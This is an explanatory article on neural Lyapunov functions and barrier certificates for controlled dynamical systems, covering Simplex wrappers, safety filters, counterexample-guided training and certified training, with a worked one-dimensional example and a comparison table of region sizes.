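# Neural Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates: safety envelopes that are learned and then formally checked

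## What is a safety envelope, and what must be proved about one that is a neural network?

A safety envelope is the set of states from which a controlled system stays safe, or from which it returns to its target. For an aircraft, for example, it could be the combinations of speed, altitude and attitude from which the controls can always bring the plane back to level flight. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, has two classic tools for proving that a proposed envelope is valid. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that falls along every path the system can take, which forces the system to settle at its target. A barrier certificate is a function whose sign separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones.

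Engineers used to derive such functions by hand, and later had computers search for them among polynomials. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions and barriers, then used a separate program, called a verifier, to prove that the trained network meets the required conditions at every state in some region. A Lyapunov function or barrier that is a neural network is called a neural certificate.

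### The system, its controller and the wrapper

The *state* $x$ of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as its position and speed. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes, $\dot x = f(x,u)$, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of $x$ with time and $u$ is the control, such as thrust, steering angle or motor torque. A *controller* is a program $\pi$ that computes the control from the state, $u=\pi(x)$. Substituting it into the dynamics gives the *closed loop*, $\dot x = f(x,\pi(x))$, in which the starting state determines the whole future.

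A trained network that acts as the controller is the *learned core* of the system. It may perform very well and still do something badly wrong in a state that its training didn't cover. A *wrapper* is any component around the core that can monitor, correct or replace its actions.

The best-known wrapper, the Simplex architecture, predates the neural controllers that engineers now put inside it. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". A complex, untrusted controller runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified one when the system gets close to an unsafe state. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the original purpose was to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it ran.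 The monitor needs a set of *recoverable* states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as states from which the simple controller keeps the system inside that same set forever. The monitor commonly uses a slightly smaller set, to leave a margin for how far the state can move in one time step. Sha points out that it only has to check whether the complex controller's command leads to a recoverable state, not whether the command is a good one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose complex main controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a second controller based on the older 747's control laws. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, replaced the complex controller with a neural network. They also changed what happens after a switch, since in the traditional version the simple controller then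 stays in control.

If the recoverable set is too large, the monitor switches to the fallback too late, and if it is too small, the monitor keeps the core out of states that the core could have handled. The set depends on the fallback, so a cautious fallback gives a small envelope however good the core is. Researchers therefore want larger and more irregularly shaped envelopes, and ways to prove that such envelopes are sound.

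### Settling at the target: Lyapunov functions

A system with a single number for its state is enough to show most of what matters. Let

$$\dot x = -x + x^3 = -x\,(1-x^2),$$

with no control for now. If $|x|$ is below 1, the first term wins and the state shrinks towards 0. If $|x|$ is above 1, the cubic term wins and the state grows without limit. At exactly 1 or −1 the two balance, in the way a pencil balances on its point. So the true envelope is $-1<x<1$, and any method of proof can be held up against that answer.

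A set $S$ is *invariant* if the system, once inside, does not leave:

$$x(0)\in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t)\in S \ \text{ for all } t\ge 0.$$

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed loop as safe on a set when the set is invariant. In the example, the interval $|x|\le 0.9$ is invariant because the state moves inwards at both ends, but the interval $|x|\le 1.04$ is not.

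Checking invariance by following trajectories would mean following infinitely many of them for an infinite time. Lyapunov's method gets round this by asking a question about each state separately. With the target at 0 and the closed loop written $\dot x=f(x)$, a *Lyapunov function* on a domain $D$ is a function $V$ with

$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0 \ \text{ and } \ \dot V(x)=\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<0 \quad\text{for all } x\in D,\ x\ne 0.$$

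Here $\nabla V$ is the gradient, the list of slopes of $V$ in each direction, and $\nabla V\cdot f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the system moves. We can compute this rate from the current state alone, without simulation. The conditions suffice because $V$ can never go below zero and keeps falling everywhere in $D$ except at the target.

The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system does settle:

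$$\mathcal R=\{x_0 : x(t)\to 0 \text{ as } t\to\infty \text{ when } x(0)=x_0\}.$$

Usually nobody can write $\mathcal R$ down, but a Lyapunov function gives a set that is guaranteed to lie inside it. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) states that if the whole set $\{x: V(x)\le\beta\}$ lies inside the domain $D$ for some level $\beta$, then that set is invariant and every trajectory in it goes to the target. If the set extends beyond $D$, a trajectory can leave $D$ even while $V$ decreases at every moment, for example when the state includes both a position and a speed, and nothing is known about $V$ outside $D$.

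A neural network enters as the formula for $V$. Many networks are built from *ReLU* neurons, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$: the output is zero for a negative input, and a positive input passes through unchanged. Two such neurons make an absolute value,

$$V(x)=|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

so $V(x)=|x|$ is a neural network, if a very small one. Its exact check takes a line of algebra. On each side of zero the network is a straight line, and in both cases

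$$\dot V(x) = -|x|+|x|^3=-|x|\,(1-x^2),$$

which is negative exactly when $0<|x|<1$. Every interval $|x|\le\beta$ with $\beta<1$ is therefore inside the region of attraction, and this V recovers the whole of the true envelope.

Computing $\dot V$ requires a slope, but $|x|$ has a kink at zero, where it has no slope. This does no harm in the example because the kink is at the target, the one state where the condition on $\dot V$ does not apply. A larger ReLU network has kinks in many places. Chang and colleagues therefore used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU.

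### Why a sample of states is not enough

Suppose somebody trains this network without knowing the algebra and wants to show that $V$ falls throughout the domain $|x|\le 1.04$. They might test ten evenly spaced points, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95 (the system is symmetric, so testing the negative side adds nothing). $\dot V$ is negative at all ten. The margins don't look suspicious either. $\dot V$ is about −0.05 at the first point and about −0.09 at the last, so the point nearest the edge passes by more than the one nearest the target.

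The claim is still false. At $x=1.02$, inside the domain, $\dot x = -1.02+1.0612=+0.041$, so $V$ rises. A trajectory starting there leaves the domain after about 0.33 units of time and goes to infinity at about 1.62. The claim fails between 1 and 1.04 on each side, which is just under 4% of the domain. The next grid point would have been 1.05, just outside the domain.

Random points are only a little better. Ten of them miss the failure region about two times in three, and a hundred still miss it about one time in fifty. When the state is a single number, adding more points takes little computation. When it has twelve numbers, a grid of ten values per number already has a trillion points and still leaves gaps. The proof requires $\dot V<0$ at every instant of a trajectory, and a trajectory passes through the states between the test points. Chang and colleagues therefore insist that the guarantee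 has to hold over all the states in the domain, and that estimating how far a candidate violates the conditions is not enough.

The ten test points failed on a question that was itself badly put, since $|x|$ is a perfectly good Lyapunov function and only the domain was too big. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on one of the leading verifiers, warn against demanding a fall in $V$ over an entire box of states, because this is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists. They ask for something weaker: at every state in the box, either $V$ falls or the state lies outside the level that is up for proof. In the example that reads

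$$\dot V(x)<0 \quad\text{or}\quad V(x)\ge\rho,\qquad\text{for all } x\ne0 \text{ with } |x|\le 1.04.$$

This is true everywhere for $\rho=1$, which proves the entire region $|x|<1$, but it is false for $\rho=1.01$, for instance at $x=1.005$. Proving a neural envelope therefore means proving that a formula containing the network, its slopes, the dynamics and the controller holds for every input in a continuous range. How a verifier does this for networks with more than two neurons is a separate topic.

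### Keeping out of the unsafe set: barrier certificates

Often the system has no single target, and the requirement is just that it never enters some set of bad states. Chang and colleagues note that the Lyapunov conditions alone don't deliver this, since a system can swing very far out before it comes back. A *barrier certificate* addresses the requirement directly. Let $X_0$ be the possible starting states and $X_u$ the unsafe ones, and let the controller be fixed. Then $h$ is a barrier certificate if

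$$h(x)\ge 0 \text{ on } X_0,\qquad h(x)<0 \text{ on } X_u,\qquad \dot h(x)>0 \text{ wherever } h(x)=0.$$

A trajectory from a starting state to an unsafe one would have to cross the surface $h=0$ with $h$ decreasing, which is impossible because $h$ is increasing along trajectories everywhere on that surface. (Many papers reverse the signs, so that the safe side is where $h \le 0$.) The conditions don't restrict how $h$ changes in the interior, where $h>0$, and they don't guarantee that the system settles. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* notes that this method avoids computing the set of reachable states, which is usually the hard part for nonlinear systems.

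In the example, let the system start anywhere in $|x|\le0.5$ and let $|x|\ge1$ be unsafe. Then $h(x)=0.9-|x|$ is a barrier certificate, because it is at least 0.4 on the starting states, negative on the unsafe ones, and increasing at a rate of 0.171 where $|x|=0.9$. This barrier is a constant minus the Lyapunov function $V=|x|$. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) observe in their survey, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, that every Lyapunov function yields a family of barriers in this way, one for each level.

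The idea that only the boundary matters goes back to the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo in the 1940s. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives his theorem in modern form: if the gradient of $h$ is nonzero everywhere on the boundary, the set $\{h\ge0\}$ is invariant if and only if $\dot h\ge0$ at every boundary point. For a ReLU barrier the kinks are a problem, because the boundary may run through them. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) handles this with a generalised version of Nagumo's theorem that covers sets with corners. The method splits the network into its linear pieces and checks only the boundary, both within each piece and where pieces meet.

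### When there is a control to choose

So far the controller has been fixed. A wrapper is in a different position, since it can still pick the control, and the useful question is whether *some* allowed control keeps the system inside. For systems of the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, with $u$ limited to a set $U$, a *control barrier function* (CBF) is a function $h$ with

$$\max_{u\in U}\ \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))\qquad\text{for all } x \text{ with } h(x)\ge 0,$$

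where $\alpha$ is some continuous, strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, often just a positive constant times $h$. Deep inside the set $\alpha(h)$ is large, so $h$ may fall fast. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge, where $\alpha(0)=0$, not at all. This is enough for safety because a controller that always picks a control satisfying the inequality (and that varies smoothly enough with the state) meets Nagumo's condition on the boundary. Earlier definitions demanded $\dot h\ge0$ throughout the set, which Ames and colleagues call stronger than necessary. In the running example the older condition would forbid the state ever to move away from zero.

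Adding a control to the example gives $\dot x=-x+x^3+u$ with $|u|\le0.5$, and the control can hold the state in a wider interval than before. To find how much wider, we can try $h(x)=c-|x|$ for some width $c$. Because $\dot h$ is linear in $u$, only the extreme controls need testing, as Li and colleagues point out. For positive $x$ the best control is $u=-0.5$, a full push inwards, which gives $\dot h = x-x^3+0.5$. At $x=1.19$ this is +0.005, so $1.19-|x|$ is a valid control barrier function. At $x=1.20$ it is −0.028, so $1.20-|x|$ is not. A full push exactly balances the drift at about $x=1.1915$, and the control can't bring the state back from beyond that point.

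No choice of $\alpha$ can make the wider barrier valid, because the right-hand side is always zero at $h=0$. A steeper $\alpha$ does shrink the region where the condition fails. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the condition for $1.20-|x|$ fails only where $|x|$ exceeds about 1.1935, roughly half a percent of the set. With $\alpha(h)=10h$, it fails only above about 1.198, less than a fifth of one percent of the set, so a sampling test could easily miss the violation.

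A failed check is more conclusive for a barrier than for a Lyapunov function. When a candidate $V$ fails, a better-trained one might still succeed on the same system. For barriers, a converse theorem from Ames and colleagues shows that if any controller can keep a bounded set invariant, then the function $h$ that defines the set satisfies the condition, provided $h$ is smooth and its slope does not vanish on the boundary. So $1.20-|x|$ fails because no controller with this much push can keep the system in the set $|x|\le1.20$.

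### What a safety filter does near the edge

A valid control barrier function turns into a wrapper almost for free. A *safety filter* takes the control $u_{\text{nom}}$ that the core asks for and changes it as little as possible. In the form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives, with the limits on the control included, it computes

$$u^*(x)=\arg\min_{u\in U}\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}(x)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha\,h(x).$$

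This is a small quadratic program, which a computer can solve afresh at every time step. For the example with $h=1.19-|x|$ and $\alpha=1$ it can be done by hand. For positive $x$ the constraint simplifies to $u\le 1.19-x^3$. Suppose the core is badly broken and always asks for $u=+0.5$, a full push outwards:

| State $x$ | Largest control the barrier allows | Control after the filter | Speed without filter | Speed with filter |
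|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.065 | 0.500 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| 0.90 | 0.461 | 0.461 | +0.329 | +0.290 |
| 1.00 | 0.190 | 0.190 | +0.500 | +0.190 |
| 1.10 | −0.141 | −0.141 | +0.731 | +0.090 |
| 1.19 | −0.495 | −0.495 | +0.995 | 0.000 |

Up to about $x=0.884$ the filter does nothing. From there on it trims the request, a little at first, and past 1.06 or so it reverses the direction of the push. With the filter active the closed loop becomes $\dot x=1.19-x$, so the state creeps up on 1.19 and never gets there. The core has been as harmful as it could be and the system is still inside. (It is also stuck at the edge doing nothing useful, which no barrier condition rules out.)

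With the invalid barrier $1.20-|x|$, the same filter appears to work just as well at first. The state moves outwards along $\dot x = 1.20-x$ until it reaches about 1.1935, where the constraint requires $u=-0.5$, the strongest inward push available. Even that push leaves the state drifting outwards at 0.0065, so it has already passed the point where the control could stop it. A moment later the constraint requires a stronger push than the system has, and the quadratic program has no solution. A safety filter's guarantee therefore depends entirely on its barrier being valid. This barrier is off by only one hundredth of a unit, but the error is near the boundary, where the filter is needed.

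Limits on the control make this hard in practice. Without them, there would be systematic recipes for sets that some controller can keep invariant, as Singletary and colleagues explain. With them, the exact answer is the solution of a partial differential equation, and the computation needed to solve it grows steeply with the number of state variables. Their alternative uses no neural network. They start from a small set known to be invariant under a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. A state counts as inside the envelope if a simulation of the backup from that state respects all the limits for a fixed time and ends in the small set. Their wrapper mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, using a weight that moves from 0 to 1 as the aircraft nears the edge of the envelope, whereas a fully switching wrapper takes over altogether. They flew it on the VISTA, a modified F-16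 fighter jet, in fourteen test scenarios over five flights, with limits on g-force and altitude and a geofence. The aircraft stayed within every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The drawbacks are that the aircraft has to run the simulation in flight, and that the size of the envelope is limited by the backup manoeuvre, which has to be specified beforehand.

### From hand-derived functions to trained ones

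For most of the history of these methods, the hard part has been finding the function. Dawson and colleagues describe doing this by hand as a matter of intuition and luck, guessing a form for the function and then tuning its coefficients. Linear systems are the exception, since every stable one has a quadratic Lyapunov function that standard software can find. For polynomial dynamics, the sum-of-squares method requires the relevant expressions to be sums of squares of polynomials, which can't be negative anywhere. This turns a claim about infinitely many states into a finite convex optimisation, and a solution proves the claim. The first uses of neural networks to find these functions were small and mostly forgotten. Dawson and colleagues trace them to a 1994 paper by Prokhorov, then to Serpen, who framed the search as an optimisation problem in 2005, and to work by Noroozi and co-authors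 in 2008 on systems with two and three state variables. Interest returned with the deep learning boom. In 2018, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained a network to estimate the region of attraction of a given controller on a simulated pendulum. Chang, Roohi and Gao followed in 2019 with the first method to train a controller and its Lyapunov function together. In *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues presented what they describe as the first neural barrier certificates in April 2020.

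The case for using a network rested mostly on the limitations of polynomials. Sum-of-squares programs apply only to polynomial dynamics, the computation they need grows exponentially with the degree, and searching for a controller and a certificate together makes the problem nonconvex. Chang and colleagues add that numerical trouble often produces solutions that don't quite satisfy the conditions, and that some very simple systems settle from every starting state but have no polynomial Lyapunov function. A network can represent almost any shape, and gradient descent can fit it to any dynamics that can be written down. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function in theory, but argue that networks scale much better in practice. None of these limitations matters for the toy system above, where $x^2$ works as well as $|x|$.

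Switching from polynomials to neural networks gives up the proof that came with the polynomial. Training pushes the violations towards zero at sampled states, which Zhao and colleagues say makes a valid barrier likely but does not guarantee one. Their method therefore ends with a separate formal check, and they designed Bent-ReLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, partly to make that check easier. Chang and colleagues include the check in training. A solver searches for states that violate the conditions, each one it finds is added to the training data, and the procedure stops only when the solver proves that none are left.

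## How is a neural certificate trained, and does it cover more states than a hand-derived one?

Researchers train a neural certificate by turning each condition it must satisfy into a penalty, which is zero at any state where the condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty over sampled states.

### One loss, term by term

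For the condition $\dot V<0$, the penalty at a state $x$ is $\max(0,\ \dot V(x)+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small margin, included because a state that narrowly satisfies the condition may have a neighbour that violates it. The size of the margin is hard to choose. In the running example, with $V=|x|$ and ten test points from 0.05 to 0.95, setting $\varepsilon=0.02$ makes the penalty zero at all ten points, so training has nothing to correct, even though $V$ rises at 1.02. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the outermost point gets a small penalty, but the point at 0.05 gets one nearly seven times larger, although it already satisfies $\dot V<0$. Because $\dot V$ must shrink to zero at the target, no fixed margin can be met close to it.

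Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, write out a complete loss for a system with an unknown disturbance, $\dot x=f(x,u)+Gd$, where the size of $d$ stays below a known limit $\delta(x)$. They train $V$ and the controller $\pi$ together, on states $x_i$ from a box and states $y_j$ from the boundary of that box:

$$\begin{aligned}
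L ={}& c_1\,\operatorname{mean}_i\ \max\big(0,\ \varepsilon_1-V(x_i)\big)\\
&+ c_2\,\operatorname{mean}_{\|x_i\|\ge\mu}\ \max\big(0,\ H(x_i)+\omega(x_i)+\varepsilon_2\big)\\
&+ c_3\,\operatorname{mean}_j\ \max\big(0,\ V_l+\varepsilon_3-V(y_j)\big)\\
&+ c_4\,\operatorname{std}_j\ V(y_j),
\end{aligned}$$

$$H(x)=\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x))+\|\nabla V(x)\,G\|\,\delta(x).$$

The $c_1$ term penalises states where $V$ is not clearly positive. In the $c_2$ term, $H$ is the rate of change of $V$ under the worst disturbance, and $\omega$ is a positive function that sets how fast $V$ has to fall. This term excludes a ball of radius $\mu$ around the target, which avoids the margin problem. A persistent disturbance would stop the state from settling exactly at the target in any case. The $c_3$ term pushes $V$ above a level $V_l$ on the boundary of the box.

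The $c_4$ term, a standard deviation, is meant to enlarge the envelope. The envelope is the set where $V$ stays below its lowest value on the boundary of the box, so it fills more of the box when $V$ is nearly constant on the boundary. On a square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ gives a disc that covers 79% of the square, while $\max(|x_1|,|x_2|)$ fills all of it. These figures don't show whether either function decreases along trajectories.

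Wei and co-authors initialize both networks from the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), the standard controller for the system's linear approximation at the target, which comes with a quadratic Lyapunov function. They start with large margins and gradually reduce them. Whenever the sampled penalties for positivity and decrease are exactly zero without the margins, the program saves the weights if their region is the largest so far.

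### What the network can guarantee by construction

Some conditions need no training at all. Setting $V(x)=F(x)-F(0)$, as Wei and co-authors do, makes $V$ zero at the target whatever the weights of $F$. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) also get positivity for free, with

$$V(x)=|\phi(x)-\phi(0)|+\|(\varepsilon I+R^{\top}R)\,x\|_1,$$

where $\phi$ is a network, $R$ a trained matrix and $\varepsilon$ a small positive number. The matrix $\varepsilon I+R^\top R$ never sends a nonzero state to zero, so the second part is positive everywhere except at the target, and the first part is never negative. With a single state variable and $\phi=0$, this is a multiple of $|x|$. The verifier then only has to check that $V$ falls.

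The controller can have built-in properties too. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use

$$u(x)=c\,\tanh\!\big(N(x)-N(0)+\tanh^{-1}(u^*/c)\big),$$

where $N$ is a network, $c$ is the limit on the control and $u^*$ is the control that holds the system at its target. The output never exceeds the limit, and at the target it equals $u^*$ exactly. If it didn't, the target would not be a resting point and no Lyapunov function for it could exist. Li and colleagues tested the published controllers of an earlier method and found an output of 0.373 at the target of a double integrator (a mass that the controller pushes along a line), where the right value is zero.

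The certificate is not exact at the target because $V$ is the output of a sigmoid, which is always strictly between 0 and 1. $V$ is therefore slightly above zero at the target and may not decrease in a small set around it. The proof shows only that every trajectory starting in the envelope enters this set in finite time and stays there. The set takes up less than 0.1% of the region on every system tested.

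### The counterexample loop

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) trained certificates by penalizing violations of the certificate conditions at sampled states, then tested them on at least 100,000 random states. In every case study, at least one tested state violated a condition.

Counterexample-guided synthesis (CEGIS) puts the verifier inside the training. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate describe the loop for barriers in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020), with two components that they call the learner and the verifier:

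1. The learner trains a candidate network on a finite set of states.
2. The verifier, in their case an SMT solver (a general program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints), searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition.
3. If the solver proves that there is none, the candidate is a valid certificate and the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the solver returns one or more counterexamples, the learner adds them to its data, and training resumes.

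The raw counterexample is often a poor training point, because a solver stops at any violation, even a tiny one. In the running example on the domain $|x|\le1.04$, a solver might return $x=1.001$, where $V$ rises at a rate of only 0.002. The violation grows towards the edge at 1.04, where the rate is 0.085. Li and colleagues use a gradient search to move each counterexample towards a larger violation before adding it to the data. They also cap the number of stored states, keeping those with the largest violations. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) splits a ReLU network into its linear pieces and adds a counterexample for every piece that fails a condition.

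FOSSIL, a software tool that Abate, Peruffo and co-authors released in 2021, implements the loop for both Lyapunov functions and barriers. It is limited by its solvers. Kong and colleagues point out that SMT solvers slow down as the number of state variables grows, and that solvers which work to a numerical tolerance, such as dReal, can return states that don't violate the certificate's conditions, which adds rounds of training for no benefit.

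### Why the loop need not end

Each round fixes the violations that the verifier found, but retraining changes the whole network and can break a condition at other states. A certificate may also not exist. The running example has no Lyapunov function on all of $|x|\le1.04$, and a plain CEGIS loop would keep retraining without ever establishing that.

The loop between learner and verifier can improve at every step and still never produce a valid barrier. In the version of the example with a control of at most 0.5, the widest valid barrier of the form $c-|x|$ has $c\approx1.1915$. Suppose the learner always proposes the largest width not yet ruled out, starting at 1.20. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the verifier finds violations at $|x|$ down to 1.1935, so the learner proposes 1.1935 next. That candidate has violations down to 1.1920, the next has them down to 1.1916, and so on. Each round removes about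 three quarters of the remaining error, so the width approaches 1.1915 but never reaches it.

A learner can instead propose the middle of the remaining range. If the width has to lie between 0.5 and 2, the first proposal is 1.25, which fails and rules out widths above about 1.205. The next proposal, about 0.85, passes but gives a smaller envelope.

Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024), in *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees*, apply this to real networks. They train the whole network in the usual way, then freeze everything except the last layer. The barrier becomes $h(x)=c^\top\phi(x)+b$, with the features $\phi$ fixed and only the numbers $c$ and $b$ free. Their systems move in discrete steps, from $x$ to $x^+$, and the condition along trajectories is $h(x^+)\ge\gamma h(x)$ for a constant $\gamma$. Written out, it is

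$$c^\top\big(\phi(x^+)-\gamma\,\phi(x)\big)+(1-\gamma)\,b\ \ge\ 0.$$

At any given state this is a linear inequality in $c$ and $b$, however complicated the features are. The valid last layers therefore form a convex set, and every counterexample supplies an inequality that cuts away part of the search space. (Their actual barrier has several outputs and a matrix in place of $\gamma$, which keeps the same structure.)

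The learner proposes the *analytic centre* of the remaining set of candidate last layers, which is the point that maximises the product of the distances to all the constraints so far. It uses the centre because a cut there removes a large part of the search space, while a cut near the edge may remove almost nothing. If a valid last layer exists, the procedure finds one in a finite number of rounds. If the remaining set becomes empty, no last layer works with these features, and the features need retraining. Chen and colleagues report higher success rates and shorter run times with two verifiers. The guarantee does not cover the choice of features, and it requires a fixed controller because the inequality is no longer linear if the controller's weights can also change.

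### Training the controller at the same time

A certificate can't cover more states than its controller can handle. In the running example, no certificate reaches beyond $|x|=1$ without control. A controller that pushes inwards as hard as it can extends that limit to 1.1915. Kong and colleagues describe how engineers train a controller, fail to certify it, retrain it and try again, with little indication of what should change.

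Joint training is simple to set up because $\nabla V\cdot f(x,\pi(x))$ depends on the weights of both networks, so a gradient step on the penalty changes both $V$ and the controller $\pi$. Getting it to work is harder, since the loss can also fall because the envelope shrinks towards the target, where the conditions are easy to meet.

Chang, Roohi and Gao took their counterexamples from an SMT solver. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) worked with discrete-time systems and ReLU-type networks, for which a mixed-integer optimiser can find the worst violation exactly. Running an exact solver in every round takes a lot of compute, so Yang and co-authors (2024) replaced it with a gradient search. The search starts at random states, moves towards larger violations and projects the state back into the training box if it leaves. Because this search can miss violations, the full verifier still runs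 at the end. They also added a term that keeps trajectories from leaving the box, which allows the envelope to touch the box's edge.

### Training on boxes instead of points

In their later tutorial on the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier, Li and colleagues describe certified training as the other way to get a controller and certificate that pass the check. The loss penalises a guaranteed upper bound on the violation over a whole box of states. Gradient descent can reduce this bound because the verifier computes it with differentiable operations.

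In the running example, $\dot V=-x+x^3$ for positive $x$. A crude upper bound on $\dot V$ over an interval adds the largest value of each term. From 1.00 to 1.04 the bound is $-1+1.125=+0.125$, so the violation that the test points missed now adds to the loss. From 0.5 to 0.9 it is $-0.5+0.729=+0.229$, which is a false alarm because $\dot V$ is below −0.17 throughout that interval. Splitting the interval at 0.7 and 0.8 removes the false alarm, since the three bounds are −0.157, −0.188 and −0.071.

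Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024) built this splitting into training in their method CT-BaB (certified training with branch-and-bound). The method trains on boxes of states and splits the hard ones during training, so that most of the effort goes where the bounds are loose. The trained networks are easier to verify.

Kong and colleagues build the verification into training. They treat systems with random noise, and their certificate gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal without first entering the unsafe set. $V$ must be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 on the starting states, at least $\beta$ on the unsafe states, and it must fall on average everywhere else outside the goal. The probability is then at least $1-1/\beta$, so $\beta=20$ gives 95%. They cut the state space into cells, compute a guaranteed bound for each condition on each cell, and use the sum of the violations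 as the training loss. When the loss reaches zero, every condition is proved to hold at every state. They also prove, as a partial converse, that if a network satisfies the conditions strictly, its loss goes to zero as the cells get finer.

To limit the number of cells, the program splits only the worst ones and merges neighbours that pass by a wide margin. On a two-dimensional pendulum it used 9,227 cells, compared with 49,306 for an earlier method that trained on samples and verified afterwards, though the earlier method was about three times faster. Kong and colleagues also trained controllers and certificates jointly on four systems, including a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, and reached the 95% target on all four. Every simulated run succeeded, so the certified figure is conservative. The number of cells grows rapidly with the number of variables, which limits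 the method to about five variables.

Two other 2026 papers rely on the same principle. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* recomputes an enclosure of the surface $h=0$ in each round of training, because the surface moves whenever the weights change. It requires the system to move in the right direction everywhere in that enclosure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* uses networks that are monotone by construction and proves that such a network is a valid barrier once its loss reaches zero.

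### Zubov's theorem and a training box that grows

The box of states used for training must also be the right size. If it is too small, it cuts off part of the envelope, and if it is too large, almost every sample is a state that can't be certified. In the cart-pole system, a cart that balances a pole, the region that Li and colleagues found fills less than 1% of the training box. The problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. A region half as wide as the box in each direction fills a quarter of it in two dimensions, but only one part in 4,096 in twelve.

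Their answer starts from a theorem of Vladimir Zubov. Zubov's conditions are stricter than Lyapunov's and give the region of attraction exactly, instead of some set inside it. Suppose a smooth function $W$ is zero at the target, lies strictly between 0 and 1 elsewhere in a set $A$, tends to 1 at the edge of $A$, and satisfies

$$\nabla W(x)\cdot f(x)=-\Psi(x)\,\big(1-W(x)\big)$$

for some function $\Psi$ that is positive away from the target. Then $A$ is the whole region of attraction. The running example has a simple solution. For $W=x^2$, the left side is $-2x^2(1-x^2)$, which fits with $\Psi=2x^2$, and $W$ reaches 1 at $|x|=1$, the true edge.

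Li and colleagues use a particular solution that they can also compute by simulation,

$$W(x)=\tanh\Big(a\int_0^\infty\|x(t)\|^p\,dt\Big),\qquad x(0)=x.$$

The integral adds up the distance from the target over the whole future. If the system settles quickly enough, the integral is finite and $W<1$. If the system never settles, the integral is infinite and $W=1$. With $a=p=1$, the integral in the running example is $\tanh^{-1}|x|$, so $W$ is $|x|$, the two-neuron network from before.

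This supplies correct values of $W$ to train on, in addition to the penalty for violating Zubov's equation. Simulating every trajectory until it settles would be slow, so the program simulates only about 50 one-millisecond steps and uses the network's value at the last step for the rest of the integral. The other loss terms keep $V$ near zero at the target, push it towards 1 on the boundary of a box twice the size, and train the controller to make $V$ decrease.

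The current network also guides sampling. Gradient search collects one batch of states with $V$ well below 1, which are probably inside the region, and another with $V$ close to 1, which are probably outside. Training uses both because outside states alone tend to collapse the envelope towards the target, and inside states alone do not push it to grow.

The box also starts small and grows during training. The program periodically simulates trajectories from inside the current estimate and expands the box to include the farthest states that the converging trajectories pass through. A fixed box would exclude the starting points of trajectories that swing far out before they return.

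A CEGIS stage follows. It finds counterexamples by gradient search and includes extra terms that keep the overall shape of $V$ from changing much. Li and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed in turn. On the cart-pole, the full method passed the formal check in every run. CEGIS without the Zubov stage never produced a certificate, and neither did the full pipeline with random sampling. The Zubov stage without CEGIS gave a controller that brought every simulated trajectory to the target in all runs, but its Lyapunov function always failed the check.

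### How much larger are the regions?

Li and colleagues compare this method with three earlier neural ones: Yang and co-authors' method, CT-BaB, and DITL, a 2023 method by Wu and co-authors. Each method ran five times per system. The table gives the average volume of this method's region, in each system's own units, next to the best average among the earlier methods. The fifth column gives the $n$-th root of the ratio of these two averages, where $n$ is the number of state variables. This is roughly how many times wider the region is in each direction.

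| System (state variables) | Best earlier neural region | Li and colleagues | Ratio | Ratio per direction | Evidence for the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (2) | 130 | 303 | 2.3 | 1.5 | formal proof |
| Van der Pol oscillator (2) | 20 | 58 | 2.9 | 1.7 | formal proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor (2) | 306 | 1,169 | 3.8 | 2.0 | formal proof |
| Path tracking, strong steering (2) | 24 | 122 | 5.1 | 2.3 | formal proof |
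| Pendulum, strong motor (2) | 488 | 2,947 | 6.0 | 2.5 | formal proof |
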